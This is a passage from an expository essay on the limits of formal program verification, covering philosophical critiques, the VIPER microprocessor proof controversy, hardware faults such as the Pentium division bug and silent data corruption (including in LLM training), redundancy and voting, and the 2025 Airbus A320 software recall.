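Every bug described so far in a verified system was a mistake that somebody could find and fix. But some critics have argued that even the most carefully written proofs of programs cannot deliver what people want from them. The two best-known arguments appeared nine years apart in *Communications of the ACM*, one about the people who read proofs and the other about the machines that run programs.

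### Proofs that nobody reads

According to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, program verification "is bound to fail". Their main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof makes a theorem believable only after other mathematicians have read it, put it in their own terms, generalised it and used it.
2. Proofs of real programs are so long and dull that nobody will do this for them.
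3. So these proofs cannot make anyone more confident in a program.

They had good evidence for the first premise. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group reached the American result by a different method.

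Proofs written for people leave out most of the steps, so readers have to judge whether someone could fill the gaps. A machine-checked proof has no gaps, so it doesn't matter whether anyone finds it interesting to read. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) agreed that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but did not think this was much to worry about.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the message would never appear, because any large and complex human artefact is imperfect. They were wrong, since the proof of the seL4 kernel succeeded, with about 27 lines of proof per line of code, less than half the ratio in their example. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recalls that when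 the De Millo paper was chosen for a collection of classics, a colleague of the editor thought it guilty of "polemical overreach", which is a fair criticism of the prediction.

Other parts of the paper have held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof checker can check. That step can be large, as with the French national railway's payroll, which used more than 3,000 pay rates.

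De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a match between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it to match the specification, or change the specification in response to the failure. After a few rounds, both may contain the same mistake. The problem is worse when an AI model derives the specification from the code, as in the project to formalise CPython.

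Social scrutiny still matters for machine-checked proofs, but people now apply it to the checker and the specification rather than the proof. Many people have tried to break Lean's kernel, which is a good reason to trust it more once its developers have fixed the bugs. This is better than what De Millo and colleagues foresaw, since the checker and specification are usually much shorter than the proof, but it only works if somebody reads the specification.

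Their last worry was overconfidence. Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had no special provision for handling errors because its designers held that errors "should not occur in verified programs". The Ariane 5 engineers were just as confident about their unprotected conversions, though they had only an informal argument.

### An abstract program and a running one

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that the obstacle was the difference between mathematics and physical things, and would remain even if everyone read every proof. The argument runs roughly as follows:

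1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
3. We can learn what a physical process will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

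*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), an angry reply from ten verification researchers, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". It accused him of attacking a straw man, because the field did not claim to offer absolute guarantees about hardware. That was mostly true of what researchers wrote when they were being careful. McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) gives the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases", but the same draft lists five things that can go wrong after a proof, including a failing machine and a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted. Hoare wrote in 1986 that computers are mathematical machines, then added that "all the actual evidence" was against this and similar principles, but Fetzer quoted the principles without this retraction.

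Ladkin thought Fetzer's argument had a trivial counterexample. If the specification is "P or not P", where P is any statement, then every program satisfies it and the proof takes a couple of lines, so programs can be proved correct. The example shows that correctness is relative to a specification, but it does little to answer Fetzer, because a specification that is true whatever happens can't help us predict what a machine will do. Graydon (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, replied to Ladkin that safety depends on what software causes real chips to do. If nobody can prove that, somebody has to supply other evidence, such as tests.

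Another objection is that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He offered a deductive argument, which readers can check only with their brains, which are physical and make mistakes. If physical fallibility makes it impossible to verify a program, it should also make it impossible to verify Fetzer's argument. This would be a strong objection if Fetzer thought fallible checks were worthless. But he told the ten researchers that he did not consider verification useless, only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He can consistently hold that no check is infallible, including any check of his own argument.

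In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise gave what seems to be the best reply, which is that all applied mathematics has the same gap. Engineers prove theorems about a mathematical model of a bridge and rely on the real bridge because they have evidence that the model fits it. Barwise called confusing a model with the thing modelled the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that many verification researchers had committed it. But a gap between model and machine is a reason to check the fit, and models of computers are unusually good.

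Logical models describe hardware well partly because engineers design the hardware to fit them. In the 5-volt logic chips common at the time, an input above 2 volts counted as 1 and an input below 0.8 volts counted as 0. Each gate had to put out at least 2.4 volts for a 1 and at most 0.4 volts for a 0. A disturbance of less than 0.4 volts on the way to the next gate therefore made no difference, and that gate put out a clean signal again. Small physical deviations disappear at each step instead of building up, so a theorem about ones and zeros can describe billions of operations in a row.

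Paulson makes a similar comparison with physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes but are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing, and seL4's developers have not. They still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect. Testing cannot replace the proof either, because a computer that passes its tests can still fail under conditions that nobody tested. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, whereas a short drive in an ordinary car is enough to predict how it will handle a steep hill.

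Fetzer was right that there are no absolute guarantees, because every such proof depends on the machine behaving as the model describes, and only observation can support that. But we can still learn something about a machine from a proof. Suppose someone has proved that a search program never reads outside its array, and on one laptop it does. The proof then shows that the mistake must be somewhere in the trusted base, perhaps in the compiler or the chip, rather than in the search program.

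### What had been proved about VIPER

This philosophical dispute became a commercial one over a British microprocessor called VIPER. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed it for jobs in which a computer error could kill people. Kershaw (1987), one of its designers, wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that computers could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft and nuclear reactors but were not yet reliable enough to be put in charge of human lives. The designers kept VIPER simple. It had few instructions, did without ordinary interrupts (signals that make a processor drop one task for another), and stopped if it detected an error in itself. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, a minister expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s.

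VIPER's promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement claimed a proof for the gate-level design, the detailed plan of the chip's logic circuits. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail. Avra Cohn, who had done the formal proofs at Cambridge, reported in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that progress on the proofs differed greatly between levels.

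| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | What each instruction does to memory and the visible registers | The standard for the other levels |
| Major-state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | The main units, such as the arithmetic unit, and the data passing between them | Cohn worked out its behaviour but did not finish comparing it with the top level |
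| Gate-level design | The logic circuits | No formal proof; a designer had checked it by simulation |

Even the completed proof did not show that VIPER added correctly. The top-level specification and the major-state model used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what that symbol meant.

The work on the block model took several million steps of inference and covered arithmetic. But because the top-level specification didn't cover resets during an instruction or the use of the time-out facility, the work assumed that neither happened. A fully verified block model could therefore still have handled resets wrongly.

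The models were also only loosely connected to the chips. Manufacturing was already under way when Cambridge started on the major-state model. The work revealed small errors in that model and in the top-level specification, but the finished chips did not appear to have them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This mismatch weakens the proof as evidence about the chips, since an error in the chips could just as easily have been missing from the models. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when translating the block diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing.

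Windley (1990), in *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip*, passed on a news report that Teknis, VIPER's first commercial user, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. The Australian company was using the chip in a control system for railway signals and crossings. Charter Technologies, the British company that sold VIPER under licence, then sued the Ministry of Defence. The ministry answered that VIPER had been "verified by the best methods available", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that the comments from Cambridge concerned the rigour of the proof process (Hansard, 1991). The lawsuit ended in June 1991 without a ruling, and by then Hansard's *Charter Technologies Liquidation* was recording questions about the company's liquidators.

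MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. He was right, but the advertisements were misleading under almost any meaning of the word. Cohn agreed with Fetzer that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, and was willing to attribute that part of the advertising to imprecise wording. People can prove theorems about the gate-level design, because it is an abstract object, but nobody had done so. The ministry replied that no errors had come to light. This was relevant evidence about the chip's quality, but it came from testing and use, and the advertisements had offered customers a proof.

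### The world outside the model

Cohn's objection applied to intentions as well as chips. A designer can write down what a chip is for, but nobody can prove mathematically that the written version matches the intention. Smith's 1985 paper on the limits of correctness deals with this side of the problem. Logicians have a detailed theory of how descriptions relate to models, but there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Every model leaves things out, or it would be too complicated to use. But a computer acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers left out of the model, such as the Moon in the case of the Thule warning station.

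McCarthy proposed writing two specifications, one "illocutionary" and one "perlocutionary", for any program that acts on the world. McCarthy's example is a program that controls landings at an airport. The illocutionary specification covers the program's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never clears an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, pilots who follow instructions, and every aircraft using the system.

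McCarthy argued that, given a theory of pilots and aircraft, one could prove that a program meeting its first specification would also meet its second. The proof would be only as good as the theory, but somebody would at least have to write down the assumption that pilots obey, so that others could question it.

Barwise was less hopeful about such theories. A full proof that a computer system does its job would need a model of the user's beliefs, desires and physical abilities, including how well the user can handle a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. This seems right, since engineers can redesign a gate until it fits the mathematics, as in the voltage example, but can't redesign a user that way.

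### Which function does a machine compute?

Everyone in the dispute so far took it for granted that an adding machine has a definite function, addition, which it performs well or badly. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Take a calculator that accepts numbers up to 99,999,999 and can display the sum of any two of them. Now define a function *q*:

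q(x, y) = x + y if neither number is above 99,999,999, and 5 otherwise

Every answer the calculator has given or could give fits *q* as well as it fits addition, so its behaviour cannot show which of the two it computes.

An engineer could build a calculator with more digits to follow either addition or *q*. To decide which of these is a larger version of the original, we would already have to know what the original was computing. The wiring is better evidence. If the calculator contains a row of identical units, one for each digit, addition explains the design more simply than *q* does. That is a good reason to guess that the designer had addition in mind, but it is a guess about the designer rather than the machine.

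Breakdowns make the problem worse. Suppose the calculator shows 13 for 7 + 5 whenever it overheats. It has made a mistake if it is supposed to add, but it is working perfectly if its function is "addition, except when hot". Kripke held that physical facts about the machine cannot determine which description is correct. An event counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the designer intended the machine to follow.

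An ordinary processor uses the same circuit to add signed and unsigned integers, and the circuit treats overflow the same way in both cases. Only the C standard distinguishes the two cases, making the wrapped result correct for unsigned integers and leaving signed overflow undefined.

For engineering purposes, a specification solves most of Kripke's problem. If it requires the machine to give the sum of any two numbers up to 99,999,999, then 13 is a wrong answer for 7 + 5, unless the specification also sets a temperature limit that the user has exceeded. Apart from any savings in money or time, limiting the inputs also removes the need to choose between addition and *q*, because the two agree on every input the specification covers.

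Kripke would have asked what makes the designer's word "sum" mean addition. The designer has also done only a finite number of sums, all of which fit some function like *q*. Kripke found no fact about an individual that settles the matter, and appealed instead to a community whose members correct one another. Other philosophers have disputed this ever since. The question doesn't matter in practice if the domain is small enough. An adder for numbers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so its designer could write out every answer in a table. Two engineers who understood "sum" differently would find out when they compared tables. The calculator would need a table with 10¹⁶ entries, so its users have to rely on a shared understanding of the word.

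### Can software malfunction?

If a malfunction is a departure from what the designer intended, it is not obvious that software can malfunction. *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), by Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, addresses this question by distinguishing dysfunction, in which an artefact doesn't do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, in which it may do its job but also has unwanted effects. A kettle with a burnt-out element dysfunctions, while a backup program that copies every file but makes the computer extremely slow would misfunction.

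They argued that software, considered as a design shared by all its copies, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. The kettle does not work as designed, whereas every copy of the mistyped division program does exactly what its text prescribes, so on this view its programmers made the mistake.

This fits the difference between design faults and physical faults, and it explains why replacing a faulty kettle helps while reinstalling a faulty program doesn't. But the conclusion depends on treating software as a design. A single copy on a damaged disk can differ from the others by one bit and stop working, much like the kettle. And if the division program's specification requires a remainder smaller than the divisor, it seems natural to say the program doesn't do what it is supposed to. Whether to call that a malfunction seems to be a matter of wording, as long as everyone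 knows who has to fix what.

### Arithmetic and "complete" verification

A more technical argument also relies on numbers that no machine will ever handle. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) claim that nobody can completely verify software that has to implement arithmetic, which includes nearly all business and scientific software. They aim to show this without using Turing's halting problem.

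The argument uses "model" in the logician's sense, meaning any collection of objects that satisfies a given set of axioms. Robinson arithmetic is a short list of axioms about adding and multiplying. The ordinary whole numbers are one model of it. Adding a single extra object, ω, for which ω + 1 = ω, gives another, provided the rules for its sums and products are chosen suitably. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that there are infinitely many such models that differ in structure.

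Symons and Horner then argue that verifying a program means showing that every model of its specification corresponds to some model of the program. There are infinitely many models, and each needs a separate check that takes at least some minimum time, so complete verification would take forever.

The weak point is the claim that each model needs a separate check. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Hoare's twelve-line proof about the division program, for example, holds for every pair of whole numbers. If every case needed a separate check, it would be impossible to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Symons and Horner defend the claim by saying that programmers make mistakes, so we cannot assume anything about a program in advance. But a verifier doesn't need to assume anything about the program, because it works from the program's text.

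The argument also sets a stricter standard than any customer would. A payroll program will never have to handle an infinite number such as ω. Nor does a 32-bit processor implement Robinson arithmetic, because adding 1 to its largest unsigned integer gives 0, which can't happen in Robinson arithmetic. The specification for adding two unsigned 32-bit integers covers 2⁶⁴ pairs, a large but finite number.

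Symons and Horner anticipate the objection that strange models are beside the point. They reply that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there is a statement G that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, so either G or its negation can be added to them without contradiction. They claim that repeating this gives infinitely many different models made only of ordinary numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication. This seems mistaken, because G is either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so they can satisfy only one of the two extended sets of axioms. A model of the other set needs extra objects or different rules for adding and multiplying.

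They also write that every verification approach they discuss is tractable only for programs with fewer than about ten two-way branches. Yet their paper mentions hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states that people had verified with model checkers, tools that search a system's states automatically. Their case against exhaustive testing is much stronger. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing all of them at one per second would take nearly three trillion times the age of the universe, so it makes sense to try a proof instead.

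## How often does hardware compute a wrong answer?

Proofs about programs assume that the processor works as its manual describes. Engineers can check that assumption by counting how often real chips fail to do so. Wrong answers come from design faults and physical faults. Intel's Pentium, for example, had a design fault that made the results of some divisions violate the rounding standard.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

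The Pentium, which went on sale in 1993, divided floating-point numbers by a form of long division in base 4, with each digit of the quotient being −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. It chose each digit by looking up the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder in a table built into the chip. Negative digits made the method fast, because a later digit could correct one that was slightly too high. But five table entries that should have held 2 held 0. When a division used one of them, the remainder became too large for later digits to correct.

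A flawed Pentium computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33373907, but the right answer is about 1.33382045. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the number it started with. The answer is wrong by about 6 parts in 100,000, over 500 billion times the largest rounding error that the IEEE standard allows for a double-precision number.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed the fault while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers and reported it publicly in October 1994. Intel had already found it. The company estimated that one division in 9 billion would go wrong if the numbers were random, so a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which was developing a rival chip, assumed that users did far more divisions, on numbers more likely to cause trouble, and estimated one error every 24 days. Both companies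 were describing the same table, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000 because they assumed different operational profiles.

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December 1994 it offered a replacement to everyone and set aside $475 million for the cost. Intel blamed a faulty script that had dropped five entries while loading the table. Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip's circuits under a microscope in 2024, counted 16 missing entries, 11 of which caused no errors.

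Random testing is a poor way to find a fault like this, because a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing one error. Chip makers therefore turned to proof. In 1995 Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann completed a machine-checked proof that the division routine of AMD's K5 processor returned correctly rounded results. In 2009 Kaivola and colleagues at Intel published *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, a paper on the arithmetic units of the Core i7. Arithmetic suits proof well because the IEEE standard specifies it briefly and exactly. Proofs like these rule out another missing table entry, but not a bad transistor in an individual chip.

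### How a sound design goes wrong

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge or in a tiny circuit whose state can be changed by stray charge. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to turn a 0 into a 1. Traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can do the same. Engineers call this kind of error a single event upset. It does no lasting damage to the chip, and the next value written to that place will be stored correctly.

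*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 such errors per billion hours for one type of memory without error correction, or one error every 2.3 years for each device. Radiation is stronger at high altitude and during solar storms. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors space weather, reports that experts estimated aircraft memory could have about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a storm in November 2025.

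Manufacturing defects last longer. A processor contains billions of transistors, and a few may come out slightly weak. If a weak transistor delays a signal, the next circuit may read the old value. Some chips with such defects pass factory tests and begin to make errors weeks or months later. Chips also wear out, and the parts that do the most work tend to wear out first.

Software can cause physical faults too. In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip makes charge leak from the rows next to it. They flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, with as few as 139,000 reads. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurs in both old and new chips. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

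Nearly every proof about software assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. A program can obey every rule of memory safety, reading only its own data, and still change data that belongs to another program. Before 2014, programmers had no published limit on how often they could safely read the same row. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used Rowhammer on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor to flip a single bit in a neural network that recognised images. The network's accuracy fell from about 80% to under 1%.

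### Counting defective processors

A processor can give a wrong result without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. For decades most software assumed that a processor either computes correctly or visibly stops, but *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls this a fiction. A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program by itself, and Google had found some that occasionally corrupted data silently. Google called these cores "mercurial" because they failed only now and then, and a small change to a program could make one much more or less reliable.

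A mercurial core's errors can also cancel each other out. One of Google's cores encrypted data incorrectly, then made a matching mistake when decrypting it, so the original data came back intact. Any other machine that tried to decrypt the data got gibberish. Checking that decryption reverses encryption is a sensible test of the software, but it would not have exposed this core if both steps ran on it.

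Facebook, now Meta, discovered one of its faulty processors because files were disappearing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. Dixit and colleagues describe how engineers traced the problem to a single core, number 59, on one machine that had logged no errors. That core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². It also consistently got 1.1⁶⁸ wrong and 1.1⁷⁸ right.

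Core 59 failed on the same inputs on every run, as it would with a design fault, but other cores got those inputs right. Dixit and colleagues ran a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors. That suggests roughly one in a thousand, but they didn't publish exact numbers. Google also gave only a rough figure of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

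The most precise count comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. Over 32 months, they tested more than a million Alibaba Cloud processors, using 633 test programs supplied by the chip manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed each case.

| When Alibaba tested | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
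|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| On reinstalling the system, before going into service | 2.306 |
| During service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

All these chips had left the factory as good. Most of the faulty ones also passed Alibaba's first two rounds of tests, which suggests that a single round misses many faulty chips. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs were no better. The total is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues knew of faulty processors that the 633 programs could not detect.

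### Why a count of chips is not an error rate

The figure of one defective chip in a thousand is a share of devices, not the share of answers that are wrong. Most devices in the fleet make no such errors. A processor that got one answer in a thousand wrong would be even less reliable than jessicata's machine, which has a 0.01% error rate.

Suppose a company has a thousand chips, each doing a billion operations a second, and only one chip is faulty, making one error a minute. The fleet then makes one error in every 6 × 10¹³ operations. If instead one operation in a thousand gave a wrong answer, the fleet would make a billion errors a second.

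One error a minute is realistic for a faulty chip, but rates vary widely. Wang and colleagues measured how often 27 of the faulty processors failed each test. The rates ran from 0.01 to hundreds of errors a minute, and about half were above one a minute. Some of the errors depended on temperature. One processor failed one test only above 59°C, well within its permitted range, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another core failed only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they heated it up.

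The fleet average is also misleading. In the example, 999 chips work perfectly and one makes 60 errors an hour, perhaps only on inputs such as 1.1⁵³. Repeating a calculation on the same machine helps when errors are random, but core 59 would compute 1.1⁵³ as 0 on all three attempts. Running it on three different machines would almost certainly give the right answer.

Someone with one computer is unlikely to have a faulty processor, but the risk is higher for a company that spreads one job over many processors. If 0.348 in 10,000 processors are faulty, the rate Alibaba found in tests during service, a job that uses 10,000 processors has about a 29% chance of including at least one faulty processor.

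### Silent errors in AI training

Training a large language model is this kind of job. It can run for months on tens of thousands of chips that constantly share their results. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. Meta reported a similar rate for its Llama 3 model. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, silent data corruption caused 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, an average of one every nine days, not counting any corruption that went undetected.

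How much harm an error does depends on which bit is wrong. Many models train with 16-bit numbers that have 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 7 for the fraction. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the number by less than 1%, but flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. On Alibaba's faulty processors, most flipped bits in floating-point numbers were in the fraction. For 64-bit numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, which makes them less harmful but harder to notice.

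Training can also recover from some errors. It adjusts the model in many small steps, each based on the model's current performance, so later steps may undo a bad one, much as the thermostat corrected itself at the next reading. *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade this way, but others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. It also reports that the errors causing the largest immediate change aren't always the most harmful. A company may see a sudden jump in the model's error score, or it may see nothing and end up with a slightly worse model.

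*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) quotes a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient, the set of numbers that determines the next adjustment to the model, can contaminate the update on every machine taking part. The paper tested how sensitive training is to errors in different bits, operations and stages, and found that a fault in one place could do serious damage. But it didn't test training spread over many machines, the case ByteDance was worried about.

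Most of this research introduces errors deliberately, so its results depend on whether those errors resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) addresses this by simulating a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. Over three million hours of simulator time, it found that one fault could flip several bits and that errors clustered among threads that the chip runs together. An experiment that flips one random bit at a time will miss these patterns. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects, which can cause errors repeatedly during a run, and describes their cumulative effect on training as largely unexplored.

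Ma and colleagues (2025) studied real faults, using machines that a cloud company had removed from service for silent errors. They ran the same model training on these and on healthy machines, with software that made the results exactly repeatable. They needed this repeatability to distinguish hardware errors from ordinary variation in rounding. Most errors disturbed each training step only slightly, but some models still ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, and in some runs the error score jumped.

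The evidence so far suggests that training usually survives silent errors but loses an unknown amount of quality. Developers can reduce that loss by checking selected calculations, looking for odd changes in the gradients, or running parts of the job twice. *TrainSDC* describes a method that kept results close to those of fault-free training when errors were sparse. When errors were frequent, training still converged with this method but failed to converge without protection.

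### Finding bad chips and correcting bad bits

Testing before use catches most of the defective chips that are found, including 90% of those found at Alibaba. Testing during service is harder because a machine can't do its normal work during a test. Alibaba tests its machines in groups. Each group takes about two weeks and the whole fleet takes months, so a processor that goes bad may produce wrong answers for months before its next test.

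In tests on one set of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed spending more time on the programs that had found faults. Some defects show up only when the processor is hot, so they also proposed limiting its temperature, by giving it less work if necessary, which would keep a chip with such a defect within the temperatures at which it still works.

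Error-correcting memory can correct flipped bits in stored data. A simple version stores four bits of data with three check bits, each of which records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. According to Dixit and colleagues, error correction cuts the rate of radiation errors in one kind of memory by a factor of 1,000. With that reduction, the device that had an error every 2.3 years would have one every 2,300 years.

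The check bits don't catch arithmetic errors. If a core adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory will store 5 with valid check bits. Catching the error requires doing the sum again.

Lockstep processors check for wrong answers continuously. Two cores run the same instructions, either at the same time or with one a few steps behind, while a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the system has to stop or start again. Makers of chips for car brakes and steering often use lockstep, partly to meet the hardware failure targets in safety standards. It doubles the hardware and does not catch design faults shared by both cores. For example, two flawed Pentiums in lockstep would both have computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33373907, so the comparison would not have detected the error.

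### Three units and a vote

With a third unit, the system can carry on after a fault by taking the majority answer. Suppose that each unit gives a wrong answer with probability *p* = 0.001, independently of the others. The majority can be wrong only if at least two units are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

The first term is the chance that exactly two of the three units are wrong, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the chance that all three are wrong. The vote reduces the chance of a wrong answer by a factor of more than 300.

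This result assumes that the voter never fails and that the units fail independently. If the voter fails with probability 0.00001, the total failure probability is about 0.000013, and the voter causes most of the failures. If the voter is perfect but 1% of unit failures affect all three units at once, for example through a shared power supply, the total is again about 0.000013. Adding more units would barely reduce either figure.

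Voting is also less useful over a long period without repairs. By the formula, three voting units are more likely to fail than a single unit when *p* is above one half, and *p* eventually passes one half for any unit that runs long enough. If units fail at a constant rate, a group of three lasts only five sixths as long on average as one unit, because the group stops working when the second unit fails. Voting helps when missions are short compared with the life of a unit, or when failed units are replaced promptly.

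In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on lectures from 1952, John von Neumann assumed that every component could fail, including those that did the voting. He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and treating the signal as 1 if nearly all the wires carried a 1. After each logical operation, another layer of components would take majority votes among randomly chosen wires, which would move the bundle back towards full agreement.

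Von Neumann showed that if each component's error rate is below a certain threshold, a large enough bundle of wires can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired. But the bundles have to be very large. With components that fail once in 200 operations, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would still go wrong about 2.7% of the time. With 10,000 wires, the chance fell to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

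The claim by jessicata about a 0.01% error rate holds only for ordinary computers. One could build a dependable computer from parts fifty times worse by repairing the errors after every step, if the errors were independent and someone paid for thousands of copies of everything. Real chips don't need this because their transistors are already very reliable.

### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

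Voting among identical copies can't correct a design fault, because every copy has it, so engineers tried having separate teams write different programs for the same job. If the teams made their mistakes independently, the formula for three units would apply to software as well.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a separately written reference program.

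Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed together, and in some cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Some students had made the same mistake in the geometry, and others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual inputs.

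The students were less experienced than the teams who write flight software, and the experiment covered only one problem. Still, it was strong evidence against assuming independence, and anyone who multiplies the failure rates of separate programs together now has to justify doing so. Writing several versions still helped. When Knight and Leveson calculated the results of voting among three of the programs, the average failure rate was about 19 times lower than for one program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been several hundred times lower for programs this good. Using a second, separately written checker for Lean proofs also seems to help, but by less than independence would imply.

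### The Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. The air was smooth and the autopilot was on. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the American accident investigators' records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while the aircraft was switching from one elevator aileron computer to another. These computers, called ELACs, move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

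Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need a software fix. Regulators ordered airlines to install it before the next passenger flight. SIDC reports that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it by 1 December. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, about 550 of which might need a change.

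To remedy this apparent hardware fault, Airbus had airlines return to the previous version of the software, L103+. Airlines had to replace any computer that couldn't load it. The aircraft had been running L104, the newest version for its type of ELAC. AeroMorning reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

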